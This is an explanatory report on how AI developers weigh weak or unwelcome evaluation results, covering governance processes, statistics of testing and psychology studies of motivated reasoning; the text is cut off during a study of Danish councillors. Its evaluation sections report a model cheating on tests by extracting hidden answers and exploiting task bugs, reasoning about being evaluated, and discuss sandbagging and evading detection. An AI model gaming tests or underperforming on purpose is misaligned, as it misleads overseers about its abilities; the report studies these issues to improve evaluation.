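# How decision-makers handle unreliable capability and safety metrics that conflict with a chosen course

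## What the metrics are, why they are weak, and what can be done with an unwelcome one

Companies that build large AI models rely partly on test results to decide whether to continue training a model, let their own staff use it, or release it. The companies and the outside groups that test for them concede that many of these results are weak. This weakness attracts little attention until the evidence conflicts with the company's plan. For example, a test may suggest a week before launch that a model is dangerous, an expert may distrust a clean result, or a model may score too low for the product the company has promised. Someone then has to decide how much weight to give the result. Ignoring it may be reckless, but acting on it may mean holding back a harmless product because of a faulty test. Other industries met this problem earlier and have longer records of it, but AI developers use newer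 measuring methods on models that change every few months.

A capability metric, such as a benchmark score or the length of the tasks a model completes, measures what the model can do. A safety metric measures how a model behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* explains that common safety metrics are the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the results of red-teaming, in which researchers try to get round the safeguards.

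Developers tie both kinds of metric to thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which they have said they will add safeguards, delay or stop. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the published policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set capability thresholds, and eight state conditions under which they would halt development. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology if it can meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training create a known biological threat. The framework requires sufficient safeguards before release at High, and during development as well at Critical.

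Nobody can test directly whether a novice could make a weapon with a model's help. OpenAI therefore runs automated tests on proxy tasks, such as answering questions about troubleshooting laboratory work, and sets in advance a score (an "indicative threshold") at which the model may have reached the actual capability threshold. Developers also use rule-out evaluations, which are meant to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Either kind of test can raise a false alarm about a safe model or miss a dangerous one.

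### From the test team to the board

OpenAI has published how it makes deployment decisions. Before deployment, testers run the automated suite on the model and put the results, with any notes on interpreting them, into a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of leaders from across the company. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which means slower and more expensive evidence such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also reviews a Safeguards Report on the planned protections. It then sends a recommendation to the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, who makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees this process and can review decisions and demand reports, while the board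 itself can reverse a decision or order a different course. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) added that the committee can delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns.

Under the framework, OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by making a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, not just the score, and considers how robust the test method was. This is sensible, because a committee bound by a defective test would make bad decisions. But the same discretion also allows decision-makers to discount a sound test because somebody dislikes the result.

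The executives also have strong influence at every stage of the process. They appoint the advisory group's members and chair, and they can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The group commits to keeping its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as it can. Under the arrangements OpenAI announced when it made the board committee independent, the company's leadership briefs the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. The committee can therefore learn of an unwelcome result from the people whose plan it threatens. However, employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, and outsiders can read the system card, the report that a developer publishes on a model's tests and risks.

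The structure has lasted, with additions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for Californian and European law, refers to the same decision rules. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit whose board the committee belongs to, includes safety practices across all of OpenAI in its remit. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November 2026 a model had to pass one safety review before it moved from research to use by employees, and another before release. OpenAI had also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The advisory group "may" review these determinations, but it is unclear from that wording how often it does.

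It is less clear who is at the bottom of the chain. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dissolved its central Preparedness team in July 2026 and moved senior staff to other teams. OpenAI denied this and said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement report to its head of safety.

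### Why the results are weak

The metrics are weak partly because of small samples. The hardest tasks are expensive to build, so test suites contain few of them, even though they provide most of the information about the newest models. In the suite that METR uses for long software tasks, only five of 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, according to the technology news site The Decoder. If a model tries five tasks once each and solves three, the usual 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 15% to about 95%.

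A second weakness is poor elicitation. Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a model's best performance. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an old example that is still the clearest. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a class of software flaws. Another team, Project Naptime, gave the same model a better scaffold (the software through which a model uses tools and works in steps), and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. OpenAI tries to guard against poor elicitation by testing at the highest settings, with a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and it still treats the result of any single round as a lower bound on what the model can do. Only seven of the twelve policies in METR's survey include any commitment on elicitation.

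Tests also saturate when models score so high that the results no longer separate them or rule anything out. METR's suite was close to saturation by 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached "at least 16 hours", and METR regards its own measurements above that length as unreliable. A saturated rule-out test is worse than uninformative to a planner, because it fails to rule out any new model, including harmless ones.

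The tasks can also be faulty, and so can the graders, the programs or people that mark the answers. A grader that accepts only one exact output will fail a correct program for printing an extra blank line. A task can also inflate scores if it lets the model find the answer without solving the problem. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer to one task.

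A related problem is that models cheat. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a disallowed strategy instead of solving the task as set. GPT-5.6 Sol also included exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software, but warned that the rate can depend on the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions.

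Finally, a model may recognise a test. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment. A model that knows it is being tested might behave better than it would in use, making a safety metric unreliable, or deliberately underperform (known as sandbagging), making a capability metric unreliable. Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers cannot reliably undo sandbagging through extra training when humans lack the skill being tested, because there are no examples to train on. They also argue that "honeypots", staged chances to misbehave unobserved, can reveal misalignment if the model misbehaves, but that a model may behave well only because it has recognised the test.

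Safety metrics are also weak because of what they sample. According to Business Standard, Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that refusal rates on single prompts may not show how a model behaves in real use. A user can change the context step by step until the model gives an answer it would have refused at the start.

### One model, three time horizons

In METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, several of these faults affected a single number, the model's 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) defines this as the estimated time a person would need to complete tasks that an AI agent can perform successfully half the time. A ten-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a person ten hours, however long the model itself takes.

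To estimate a model's time horizon, an evaluator needs tasks of many lengths, the time a human takes to complete each one, and a record of whether the model succeeded at each attempt. Models generally succeed less often as tasks get longer, and the horizon is the task length at which a curve fitted to the model's success rate falls to 50%. METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, but it also calculated the result under two other rules.

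| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 95% interval of 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | far outside the range that the suite measures reliably |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the informative long tasks.

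A calculation with invented numbers shows how a marking rule can matter this much. A model's chance of success at a task is assumed to be 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's horizon (the task length at which its chance of success is one half), and β sets how steeply success falls with length. The model makes twenty attempts at 16-hour tasks, of which nine are honest successes, three are honest failures and eight are cheats. Counting the cheats as failures gives a success rate of 45%, discarding them gives 75%, and counting them as successes gives 85%. With β at 0.6, a fairly flat curve, the horizons are about 11, 100 and 290 hours. From the first rule to the last, the success rate not quite doubles but the horizon grows twenty-five-fold, because on a flat curve the point where success drops to one half lies far beyond the tasks tested.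 A real evaluation fits all the task lengths together, but it has the same sensitivity at the long end.

None of the three rules is simply correct. A model that steals an answer hasn't shown whether it can do the work, so counting the theft as success overstates its skill, and counting it as failure may understate it. The choice of rule also changes how the model compares with others. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts 11.3 hours roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, whereas 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, would have put GPT-5.6 Sol far ahead of both.

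METR, whose agreement with OpenAI limited what it could publish, did not regard any of the figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, which amounts to fully automated AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This seems a reasonable way to handle a broken measurement, though the conclusion then depends on evidence that came partly from the developer and on the assumption that capabilities had not jumped above the trend.

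### Three ways for a metric and a plan to collide

The most familiar conflict arises when a test indicates, shortly before a planned launch, that a model is near a capability threshold or that a safeguard sometimes fails. A developer that acts on a false alarm loses time and money, but if it ignores a real one, others may suffer most of the harm.

In another kind of conflict, a model passes a safety or capability test, but people who know the model well think the test was too easy or the elicitation too weak. For example, OpenAI launched its April 2025 update to GPT-4o on good test results, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was off. A clean safety metric can even be a reason to worry. METR took some comfort from GPT-5.6 Sol's overt misbehaviour because OpenAI had caught and reported it. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if later models showed much less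 of this behaviour, since they might have learned to evade detection.

In the remaining conflict, a capability metric is lower than the company hoped. For example, a company might announce that its next model will handle a week's work unaided, then measure it at 11 hours. Accepting that result would mainly hurt the company's revenue and reputation. It will be tempted to look for reasons the test underestimated the model, and these are easy to find because elicitation is always imperfect.

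Critics of a reassuring safety result use the same argument. Barnett and Thiergart hold that success on a test establishes a capability, at least in the test setting, whereas failure is never strong evidence that the capability is absent. OpenAI allows for an opposite argument, that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score on them does not establish that it has. The two positions are compatible, because a low score may reflect poor elicitation and a high score on a stand-in may not carry over to the real task. Together, though, they provide a respectable objection to any result. A decision-maker who raises it only against unwelcome results is practising selective scrutiny, checking those results harder than welcome ones.

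A burden-of-proof rule narrows that freedom by setting who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as past a threshold because the company could not rule that out, even though it had no direct evidence that the model had crossed it. This precaution leads to more false alarms but fewer misses.

### Six responses

A developer can *heed* an unwelcome metric by doing what it indicates, such as adding a safeguard, delaying the launch, or promising less. Heeding a metric is not always the responsible choice. A team that rebuilds its safeguards in response to a faulty grader's results uses effort that should have gone to fixing a real weakness.

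The developer can *wait for better evidence*, leaving the decision open while it gathers a different kind of information. OpenAI did this in 2026 with its model Astra. It first judged that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, then ran further evaluations, and announced on 1 September in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold. Waiting is easy to defend when the risky activity stops in the meantime, but if training or release goes on as planned, the developer has in effect already decided to proceed.

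*Re-testing* means running the same measurement again with more trials, a repaired task or stronger elicitation. Project Naptime's result shows how much this can uncover. But re-testing can also produce a false pass. If an unsafe model passes a noisy test one time in five, a developer that runs the test five times independently and keeps the best result has a 67% chance of getting a pass.

A developer can *reinterpret* a metric by keeping the number but revising what it takes the number to mean. METR did this when it declined to treat 11.3 hours as GPT-5.6 Sol's true time horizon, and its reasons applied equally to the higher and lower figures. An advisory group that discovers a benchmark's limits only after a model has crossed the indicative threshold has a weaker case for reinterpreting the result.

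Developers can also *change the metric or threshold*. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI stopped re-running capability tests on the safeguarded model, a practice it now called flawed, and chose to examine each safeguard instead. This looks like an improvement. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after Astra had neared the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, and the old text required it to halt development until it had specified safeguards to a Critical standard. OpenAI had therefore foreseen the revision, and some revision was necessary. The timing was still awkward because the new wording could help or hinder a particular model, and whether the revision was justified depends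 on what the new rules require.

Finally, a developer can *openly override* the metric: it accepts that the result points against the plan, goes ahead anyway, and records who decided and why. Any decision against what a metric indicates is an override, but an unrecorded one can be mistaken for a reinterpretation of the metric or for no conflict at all. Going ahead can be right if the metric is known to be poor and the stakes are low, or if delay is itself dangerous. A record doesn't make a reckless launch safe, but it lets others check the reasons later. OpenAI's rules allow this response, since its leadership may reject the advisory group's recommendation and accept the remaining risk. The company commits to documenting the group's reasoning and, for major deployments, to publishing its own reasons for the decision, redacted where it thinks necessary.

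## Theory: how far a weak measurement should move a decision

Whether a developer should heed or override a weak metric depends on how likely the model is to be dangerous given the test result, and on how bad each kind of mistake would be. The developer can calculate the first with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. The rule starts with the prior, the probability before the test, and adjusts it by how often the test flags dangerous models and how often it flags safe ones.

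### A poor test can reverse a decision

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is dangerous, and it has a weak test that flags 70% of dangerous models and 30% of safe ones. Of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. The test flags 70 of the dangerous models and 270 of the safe ones, so a flag raises the chance that the model is dangerous from 10% to 70 in 340, or about 21%. The test clears 30 dangerous models and 630 safe ones, so a pass lowers the chance to 30 in 660, or about 4.5%.

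The calculation is shorter in odds. The prior odds of danger are 1 to 9. A flag multiplies them by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and a clean result multiplies them by 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Statisticians call these multipliers likelihood ratios. A test that flagged 70% of dangerous models but also 70% of safe ones would have a likelihood ratio of 1, so its results would not change the odds.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this to red-teaming, where testers often report only how often their attacks succeed. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a red-team campaign would break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones, so one failed campaign cuts the odds that a model is unsafe ninefold. If the campaign would break 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, even five independent failures cut the odds less than eightfold. Testers can estimate how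 often a procedure catches dangerous models by running it on a model they know has the dangerous capability. Kaur writes that developers routinely build such reference models but almost never report the result. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether a test catches 70% of dangerous models or 20%.

### The line for holding back

A probability of 21% doesn't settle anything until someone compares the costs. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *M* the cost of releasing a dangerous model and *D* the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one. Releasing the model has an expected cost of *pM*, and holding it back has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*D*. Holding back is therefore cheaper when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*D*, which rearranges to:

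*p* > *D* / (*D* + *M*) = 1 / (1 + *M*/*D*)

If a harmful release is five times as bad as a needless delay, the developer should hold the model back when the probability that it is harmful exceeds 1/6, or about 17%. At the prior of 10%, the developer should release it. A flag from the test raises the probability to 21%, so the developer should now hold the model back, even though the test is poor and the model is probably safe.

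If each needless delay counts as one unit of loss and each miss as five, the total loss over the 1,000 models is 500 units if managers release every model, 900 if they hold every model back, and 420 if they follow the test (30 misses and 270 needless delays). About four flags in five are false alarms, so managers who override every flag will usually be right about the model in front of them. They can build up a long record of harmless overrides even though their policy leads to a greater total loss than following the test.

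The decision changes with the cost ratio:

| Cost of a harmful release, in needless delays | Line for holding back | With no test (10%) | After a flag (21%) | After a clean result (4.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | release | release | release |
| 3 | 25% | release | release | release |
| 5 | 17% | release | hold back | release |
| 10 | 9% | hold back | hold back | release |
| 20 | 4.8% | hold back | hold back | release |
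| 100 | 1% | hold back | hold back | hold back |

This test can affect the decision only when the ratio is between about 4 and 21. People who argue about the quality of a metric may actually disagree about whose losses count. Even if both accept the test result, a developer that counts mainly its own losses might set the ratio at 3 and release a flagged model, while someone who would suffer the harm might set it at 100 and hold back even a cleared one.

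Medicine has used this reasoning for decades. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* says a doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + benefit/harm), where the benefit is to patients with the disease and the harm is to those without it. Treating a patient corresponds to holding back a model. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives a lower probability, below which a doctor should withhold treatment without testing, and a higher one, above which the doctor should treat without testing. For the example test, if the benefit is five times the harm and testing itself has no downside, those limits are about 8% and 32%. Below 8%, even a flag would leave the model under the threshold for holding it back, and above 32%, even a clean result would leave it over that threshold.

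### Re-testing only the unwelcome results

Running a noisy test again is reasonable, but the result depends on which models get a second run. Suppose the developer releases a model at its first clean result and re-runs the test only after a flag, up to three runs in all. Psychologists have observed similar behaviour in experiments. Under this rule, a dangerous model is released unless the test flags it three times in a row, so the miss rate is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A safe model is held back only after three false alarms, which happens 0.3³ of the time, or about 3%.

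The developer could instead run the test three times on every model, whatever the first result, and go by the majority result. A dangerous model then passes if at least two of the three runs are clean, which has a probability of 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or about 22%. The false-alarm rate is also about 22%.

| Rule | Misses | False alarms | Cost per 1,000 models at a ratio of 5 | Cost at a ratio of 20 |
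|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 30% | 30% | 420 | 870 |
| Re-run flags only, stop at the first clean result | 66% | 3% | 353 | 1,338 |
| Majority of three runs | 22% | 22% | 302 | 626 |

At a cost ratio of five, re-running only the flags is better than a single run, because dangerous models are rare in this example and the rule removes nearly all the false alarms. Above a ratio of about seven, it is worse than a single run, and at 20 it is worse than holding back every model without testing, which costs 900. The majority rule does better than re-running only the flags at ratios of both five and 20, partly because it uses more runs.

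An openly adopted policy of holding a model back only after three flags in a row would have exactly the same error rates as selective scrutiny. Selective scrutiny misleads people because they treat the final clean result as an ordinary one, and so think the probability of danger is 4.5%, when it is 7% among models that pass under this rule. The error is larger for a model with two flags followed by a clean result. The clean result cancels only one of the flags, so the probability of danger is 21%, but the developer releases the model because it has discarded the first two results.

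A safety team can make the opposite mistake by re-running only clean results and stopping at the first flag. Misses then fall to 3%, but false alarms rise to 66%. If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, the total loss is 605 units, which is more than the loss from releasing every model untested.

Testers can keep running a test until they have seen enough, provided that they correct for doing so. A sequential rule sets in advance how strong the accumulated evidence must be whenever they stop. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) compared such a rule with simpler ones, in systems that generate an answer, check it and decide when to release it. On tasks where the system had no acceptable answer, two rules of thumb released an unacceptable one in 77% and 23% of cases. The sequential rule released none on those tasks, and it released an answer on 77% of the tasks that had an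 acceptable one, though later than the simpler rules. The percentages don't carry over to whole models, because the paper studied individual answers, but a developer that re-tests a model faces the same trade-off between speed and false passes.

### When the runs are not independent

The re-testing figures assume that runs are independent, meaning that once we know whether a model is dangerous, the result of one run doesn't help predict the next. Errors from lucky guesses are roughly independent, but a faulty grader or a weak scaffold will produce the same error every time.

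In the extreme case, 30% of dangerous models always recognise the test and behave well, and 30% of safe models always trigger the same grading fault. Re-testing then gives the same result every time, so the majority result of three or thirty runs still has a 30% miss rate. Three clean results leave the probability of danger at 4.5%, but a developer that assumed independence would calculate 0.9%. More runs reduce only chance errors, so the developer needs a different grader, scaffold or kind of test to find a shared fault.

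Partial dependence between prompts also reduces how much information a benchmark provides. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the others. Kaur uses a standard correction to calculate that if each template has 25 prompts with a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, the benchmark carries only about 29% as much information as its size suggests. An expert who sends a model a hundred messages, adapting each to the last reply, has run only one trial.

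### What a clean result rules out

A model that fails a dangerous task ten times out of ten may still be able to do it. If its true success rate on each attempt is *p*, the chance of *n* straight failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For ten trials this is about 26%. A model with that success rate would still fail all ten trials about one time in twenty.

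Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derived the formula for small medical trials and warned against inferring that a treatment is harmless because a few patients had no side effects. For samples above 30, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the "rule of three" shortcut, which puts the upper limit at about 3/*n*. It also advises reviewers to check how thoroughly the investigators looked for side effects. The equivalent check for an AI evaluation is how good the elicitation was, because the formula accounts only for sampling error.

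When a test finds no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is often the only useful result. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) reports sampling in which no harmful output appeared, so the usual exact method gave a lower limit of zero. Such a sample can't show whether harmful outputs are possible.

A tester needs 299 trials without a success to bring the upper limit down to 1%. Kaur calculates that a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 such trials, and a limit of 0.01% about 30,000. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that produces harmful output on 0.1% of such prompts would have a 59% chance of producing none across all 520.

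Kaur also relates the required sample size to how much worse an unsafe release would be than a delay. A regulator who starts from even odds and regards an unsafe release as a hundred times worse needs a clean result to cut the odds of danger a hundredfold. That takes 915 prompts if the test must distinguish a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, and about 92,000 if it must distinguish 0.01% from 0.005%. For the rarest harms, no developer could afford a large enough benchmark, so Kaur argues that developers should rely on other kinds of evidence.

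Kaur still treats clean results as evidence. If a test uses 520 prompts to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% rate, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. A model with a 1% rate would fail about five times in 520, so even one failure favors the lower rate, and a clean result favors it more strongly. When harm is much rarer, a single failure is the stronger evidence, and it counts against the model.

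*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, treats absence as a claim that testers have to establish, and presents a formal test of whether a model's success rate is below a stated safety threshold. A sequential version checks the accumulated evidence after each trial and needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. The paper also corrects for testing many capabilities at once. A developer that clears 20 capabilities, each with a 5% risk of error, may have a large risk of wrongly clearing at least one. The simplest correction divides the 5% among the 20 tests. With a 1% threshold, this raises the number of clean trials needed per capability from 299 to 597. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings rested on too few trials to support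 the policy claims attached to them.

A success rate per attempt also understates what an agent can do with many attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a 2024 evaluation of Google's Gemini 1.0 models. Testers had divided one dangerous task into four stages and started the model ten times at each stage, and it failed every time. The paper calculates how many attempts, each being one try at one stage, the model could make before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The result is at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the model back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps its progress after a failure.

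Under full reset, the model needs four successes in a row, so the risk grows roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. If it keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total, and doubling a large number of attempts can multiply the risk by up to 16 while the risk is still small. Both figures also depend on the model being no more likely to succeed in real use than it was from the testers' prepared starting points. The evaluation didn't test this. The figures would also be wrong if the attempts share a hidden cause. For example, if one unknown fact determines whether a campaign succeeds at every stage or fails at every stage, and the chance of success is 10%, two stages together have a 10% chance of success, not the 1% expected if they were independent.

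UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reaches a compatible conclusion about safety cases that rest on a model's inability to do harm. It considers them good for models with low enough capabilities, but holds that confidence in them should fall as test results approach the threshold. When a model fails every easy task, testers can underestimate its ability by a wide margin and still be right that it is below the threshold, but a model that nearly passes the hard tasks may need only a better scaffold to reach it.

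### When an override is rational

In 1954, the American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of when overriding a statistical formula is justified. The formula predicts that a certain professor will very probably go to the cinema tonight, but then his doctor reports that the professor has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would override the prediction, because the injury is certain, the formula leaves it out, and it makes the trip very unlikely.

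Meehl did not mean that people should generally trust their judgement over a formula, and the evidence since then has mostly favoured formulas. Aegisdottir, Cook and colleagues (2006) combined 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners and found statistical methods somewhat more accurate overall, with an advantage of 13% in the most stringent group of studies. But those formulas came from past cases with known outcomes, and no AI developer has hundreds of released models, some of which proved catastrophic, from which to estimate how often its tests are right. Developers therefore have less reason than clinicians to defer to their test results, and less reason to trust their own judgement about when to override them.

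A known fault in the test is the closest equivalent to a broken leg. If a developer discovers that the grader was flagging models at random, it should ignore the flag and return to its prior of 10%. At a cost ratio of five, it can then release the model. At a ratio of 20, the threshold for holding the model back is 4.8%, so the developer should still hold it back. A developer that needed the test to justify release still needs a working one, because discrediting a flag does not produce a clean result, even if the flag was wrong.

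Often a team only suspects that its grader is faulty. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the grader is broken, in which case it flags half of all models whether or not they are dangerous. A flag then raises the probability of danger to 14% rather than 21%, which is below the line at a ratio of five. In this example, a 29% chance that the grader is broken is enough to justify the override, because 21% was already close to the line. The same doubt also raises the probability of danger after a clean result from 4.5% to 7%, so a team that doubts its grader only after a flag underestimates the danger of the models that pass.

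Independent evidence can also outweigh a flag. If the developer commissions an expert study that clears 80% of safe models and only 20% of dangerous ones, and the study clears the flagged model, the probability of danger falls from 21% to about 6%. This holds only if the study's errors are unrelated to the test's and the developer would also have counted an unfavourable finding. The team's general confidence in its model isn't new evidence, because the 10% prior already includes it.

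An override can also be right when delay would leave users exposed to some other danger, because *D* is then larger and the line moves up. A developer that discovers this danger only after an unwelcome result should expect suspicion, which is one reason some companies set burden-of-proof rules in advance.

### "The metric is noisy, so ignore it"

This argument is sometimes correct. In the example with a cost ratio of five, a flag has to multiply the odds by more than 1.8 to reverse the decision. Being right 65% of the time about both safe and dangerous models is barely enough for a test to do this, and 60% is too low. But a developer that ignores a nearly useless test still has to show that its prior justifies the plan.

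A noisier measurement can call for more caution, even if the estimate stays the same. The usual mistake is to treat noise as if it made the model safer. Suppose a developer will add safeguards once a model's time horizon reaches 16 hours, and measures 11 hours. If the measurement is accurate to within 20% either way, the model is almost certainly below the threshold. If it is accurate only to within a factor of three, there is about a 25% chance that the true horizon is above 16 hours. That is enough to justify holding back if wrongly going ahead would be five times as bad as wrongly holding back. These figures treat both accuracies as 95% ranges and assume that errors are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale and that the developer has no other information about the model.

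Noise can also help the developer. If the same inaccurate test gave 20 hours, the true horizon would have about a 35% chance of being below 16. Other evidence, such as the trend across earlier models, would move either estimate towards what the developer already expected.

Real errors can lean in one direction, and which direction depends on the test. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model an evaluator who estimates danger from the most severe capability detected. In their model, a system always fails tests beyond its true ability, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. If tests for severe dangers lag behind progress, the underestimate grows and developers notice late that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI already treats its own test results as lower bounds, and *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026)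 adds that others may draw out more of a model's capability after release.

Benchmark scores can be too high or too low. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) explains that a task precise enough to serve as a benchmark is also precise enough for a developer to train on, so scores can rise without a matching gain in real use. The same paper says that benchmarks underestimate a model when a refusal, a CAPTCHA or a broken tool stops it for reasons unrelated to its ability.

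Noise is no better a reason for a company to dismiss a low capability score it dislikes. If the company that promised a week's unaided work gets its 11 hours from the test that is accurate to within a factor of three, then under the same assumptions there is about a 1% chance that the true horizon is 40 hours or more, and about an 11% chance that it is less than five and a half hours.

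## Experiments: how people treat evidence they do not want

In the example above, the miss rate more than doubled when a test was re-run only after a flag. Psychologists have tested since the 1970s whether people treat unwelcome results this way, mostly with students and on topics far from AI. The participants usually believe or hope that one answer is true, and the experimenter controls which answer the evidence supports.

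### The same study, judged by its result

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, chose 48 students with firm views on the death penalty, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared different states, and the experimenters varied which method went with which finding. The students saw each finding first, then the method and some criticisms of it. They rated how well the researchers had conducted each study on a scale from −8 to 8.

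| Group | Study supporting deterrence | Study against deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters of the death penalty, 1979 (24 people) | 1.5 | −1.6 |
| Opponents, 1979 (24 people) | −2.1 | −0.3 |
| Supporters, 2014 replication (50 people) | 4.02 | 0.78 |
| Opponents, 2014 replication (68 people) | −0.56 | 2.25 |

Supporters rated the study they agreed with 3.1 points higher than the other, and opponents rated theirs 1.8 points higher. When researchers repeated the experiment online in 2014, the gaps were 3.2 and 2.8 points. *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon* (Miller, McHoskey and colleagues, 1993) also reports substantial bias in four studies, in which people judged essays on two controversial issues. The effect on quality ratings therefore appears reliable.

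The 1979 paper's better-known claim, that mixed evidence drives the two sides further apart, has weaker support. It relied on students' own reports of how their views had changed. The 2014 replication produced similar reports, but when the same researchers randomly gave people different amounts of information, opinions moved towards the evidence. Kuhn and Lao concluded in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) that real polarisation happens but is infrequent. So a manager who receives an unwelcome test result is more likely to discount it than to become keener on the plan because of it.

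In 1979, opponents of the death penalty reported moving 0.4 points towards it when they knew only that a study had found a deterrent effect, but 0.9 points away from it once they had read the method and the criticisms. Supporters reversed in the same way after the contrary study. This fits the idea that people need a reason to reject a finding and will use one if they get it. However, there was no such reversal in 2014, because participants did not move towards the unwelcome finding even at first.

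### A stricter test for bad news

Ditto and Lopez (1992) gave students a chance to doubt a result about their own health by telling them they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* recounts that each student put a drop of saliva on a strip and waited to see if it turned green. The experimenters told some students that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, so the same result was good news for the first group and bad news for the second.

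The students who got bad news waited nearly 30 seconds longer than the others before accepting the result, and they thought the test was less accurate. About half of them tested themselves again, compared with fewer than one in five of the others. Ditto and his colleagues later found similar results with other invented diagnoses.

These studies propose that people apply a double standard of proof. They ask whether they *can* believe a welcome result, and one supporting reason is enough. They ask whether they *must* believe an unwelcome one, and a single flaw is enough reason not to. They do not feel free to believe whatever they like, so they look for an objection that a fair-minded person would accept.

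People can raise many such objections to AI evaluations, and each may be correct. To detect selective scrutiny, an outsider would therefore need to compare how much checking followed welcome and unwelcome results, rather than judge each objection on its own.

### Officials reading a simple table

Students may handle evidence worse than people who do it for a living. *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 954 Danish city councillors, 39% of all those in office. Some saw invented satisfaction figures for two schools. The first had 107 satisfied parents and 32 dissatisfied, and the second had 47 and 9. The second school did better, with 84% satisfied against 77%, but a hurried reader might choose the first because it had more satisfied parents.

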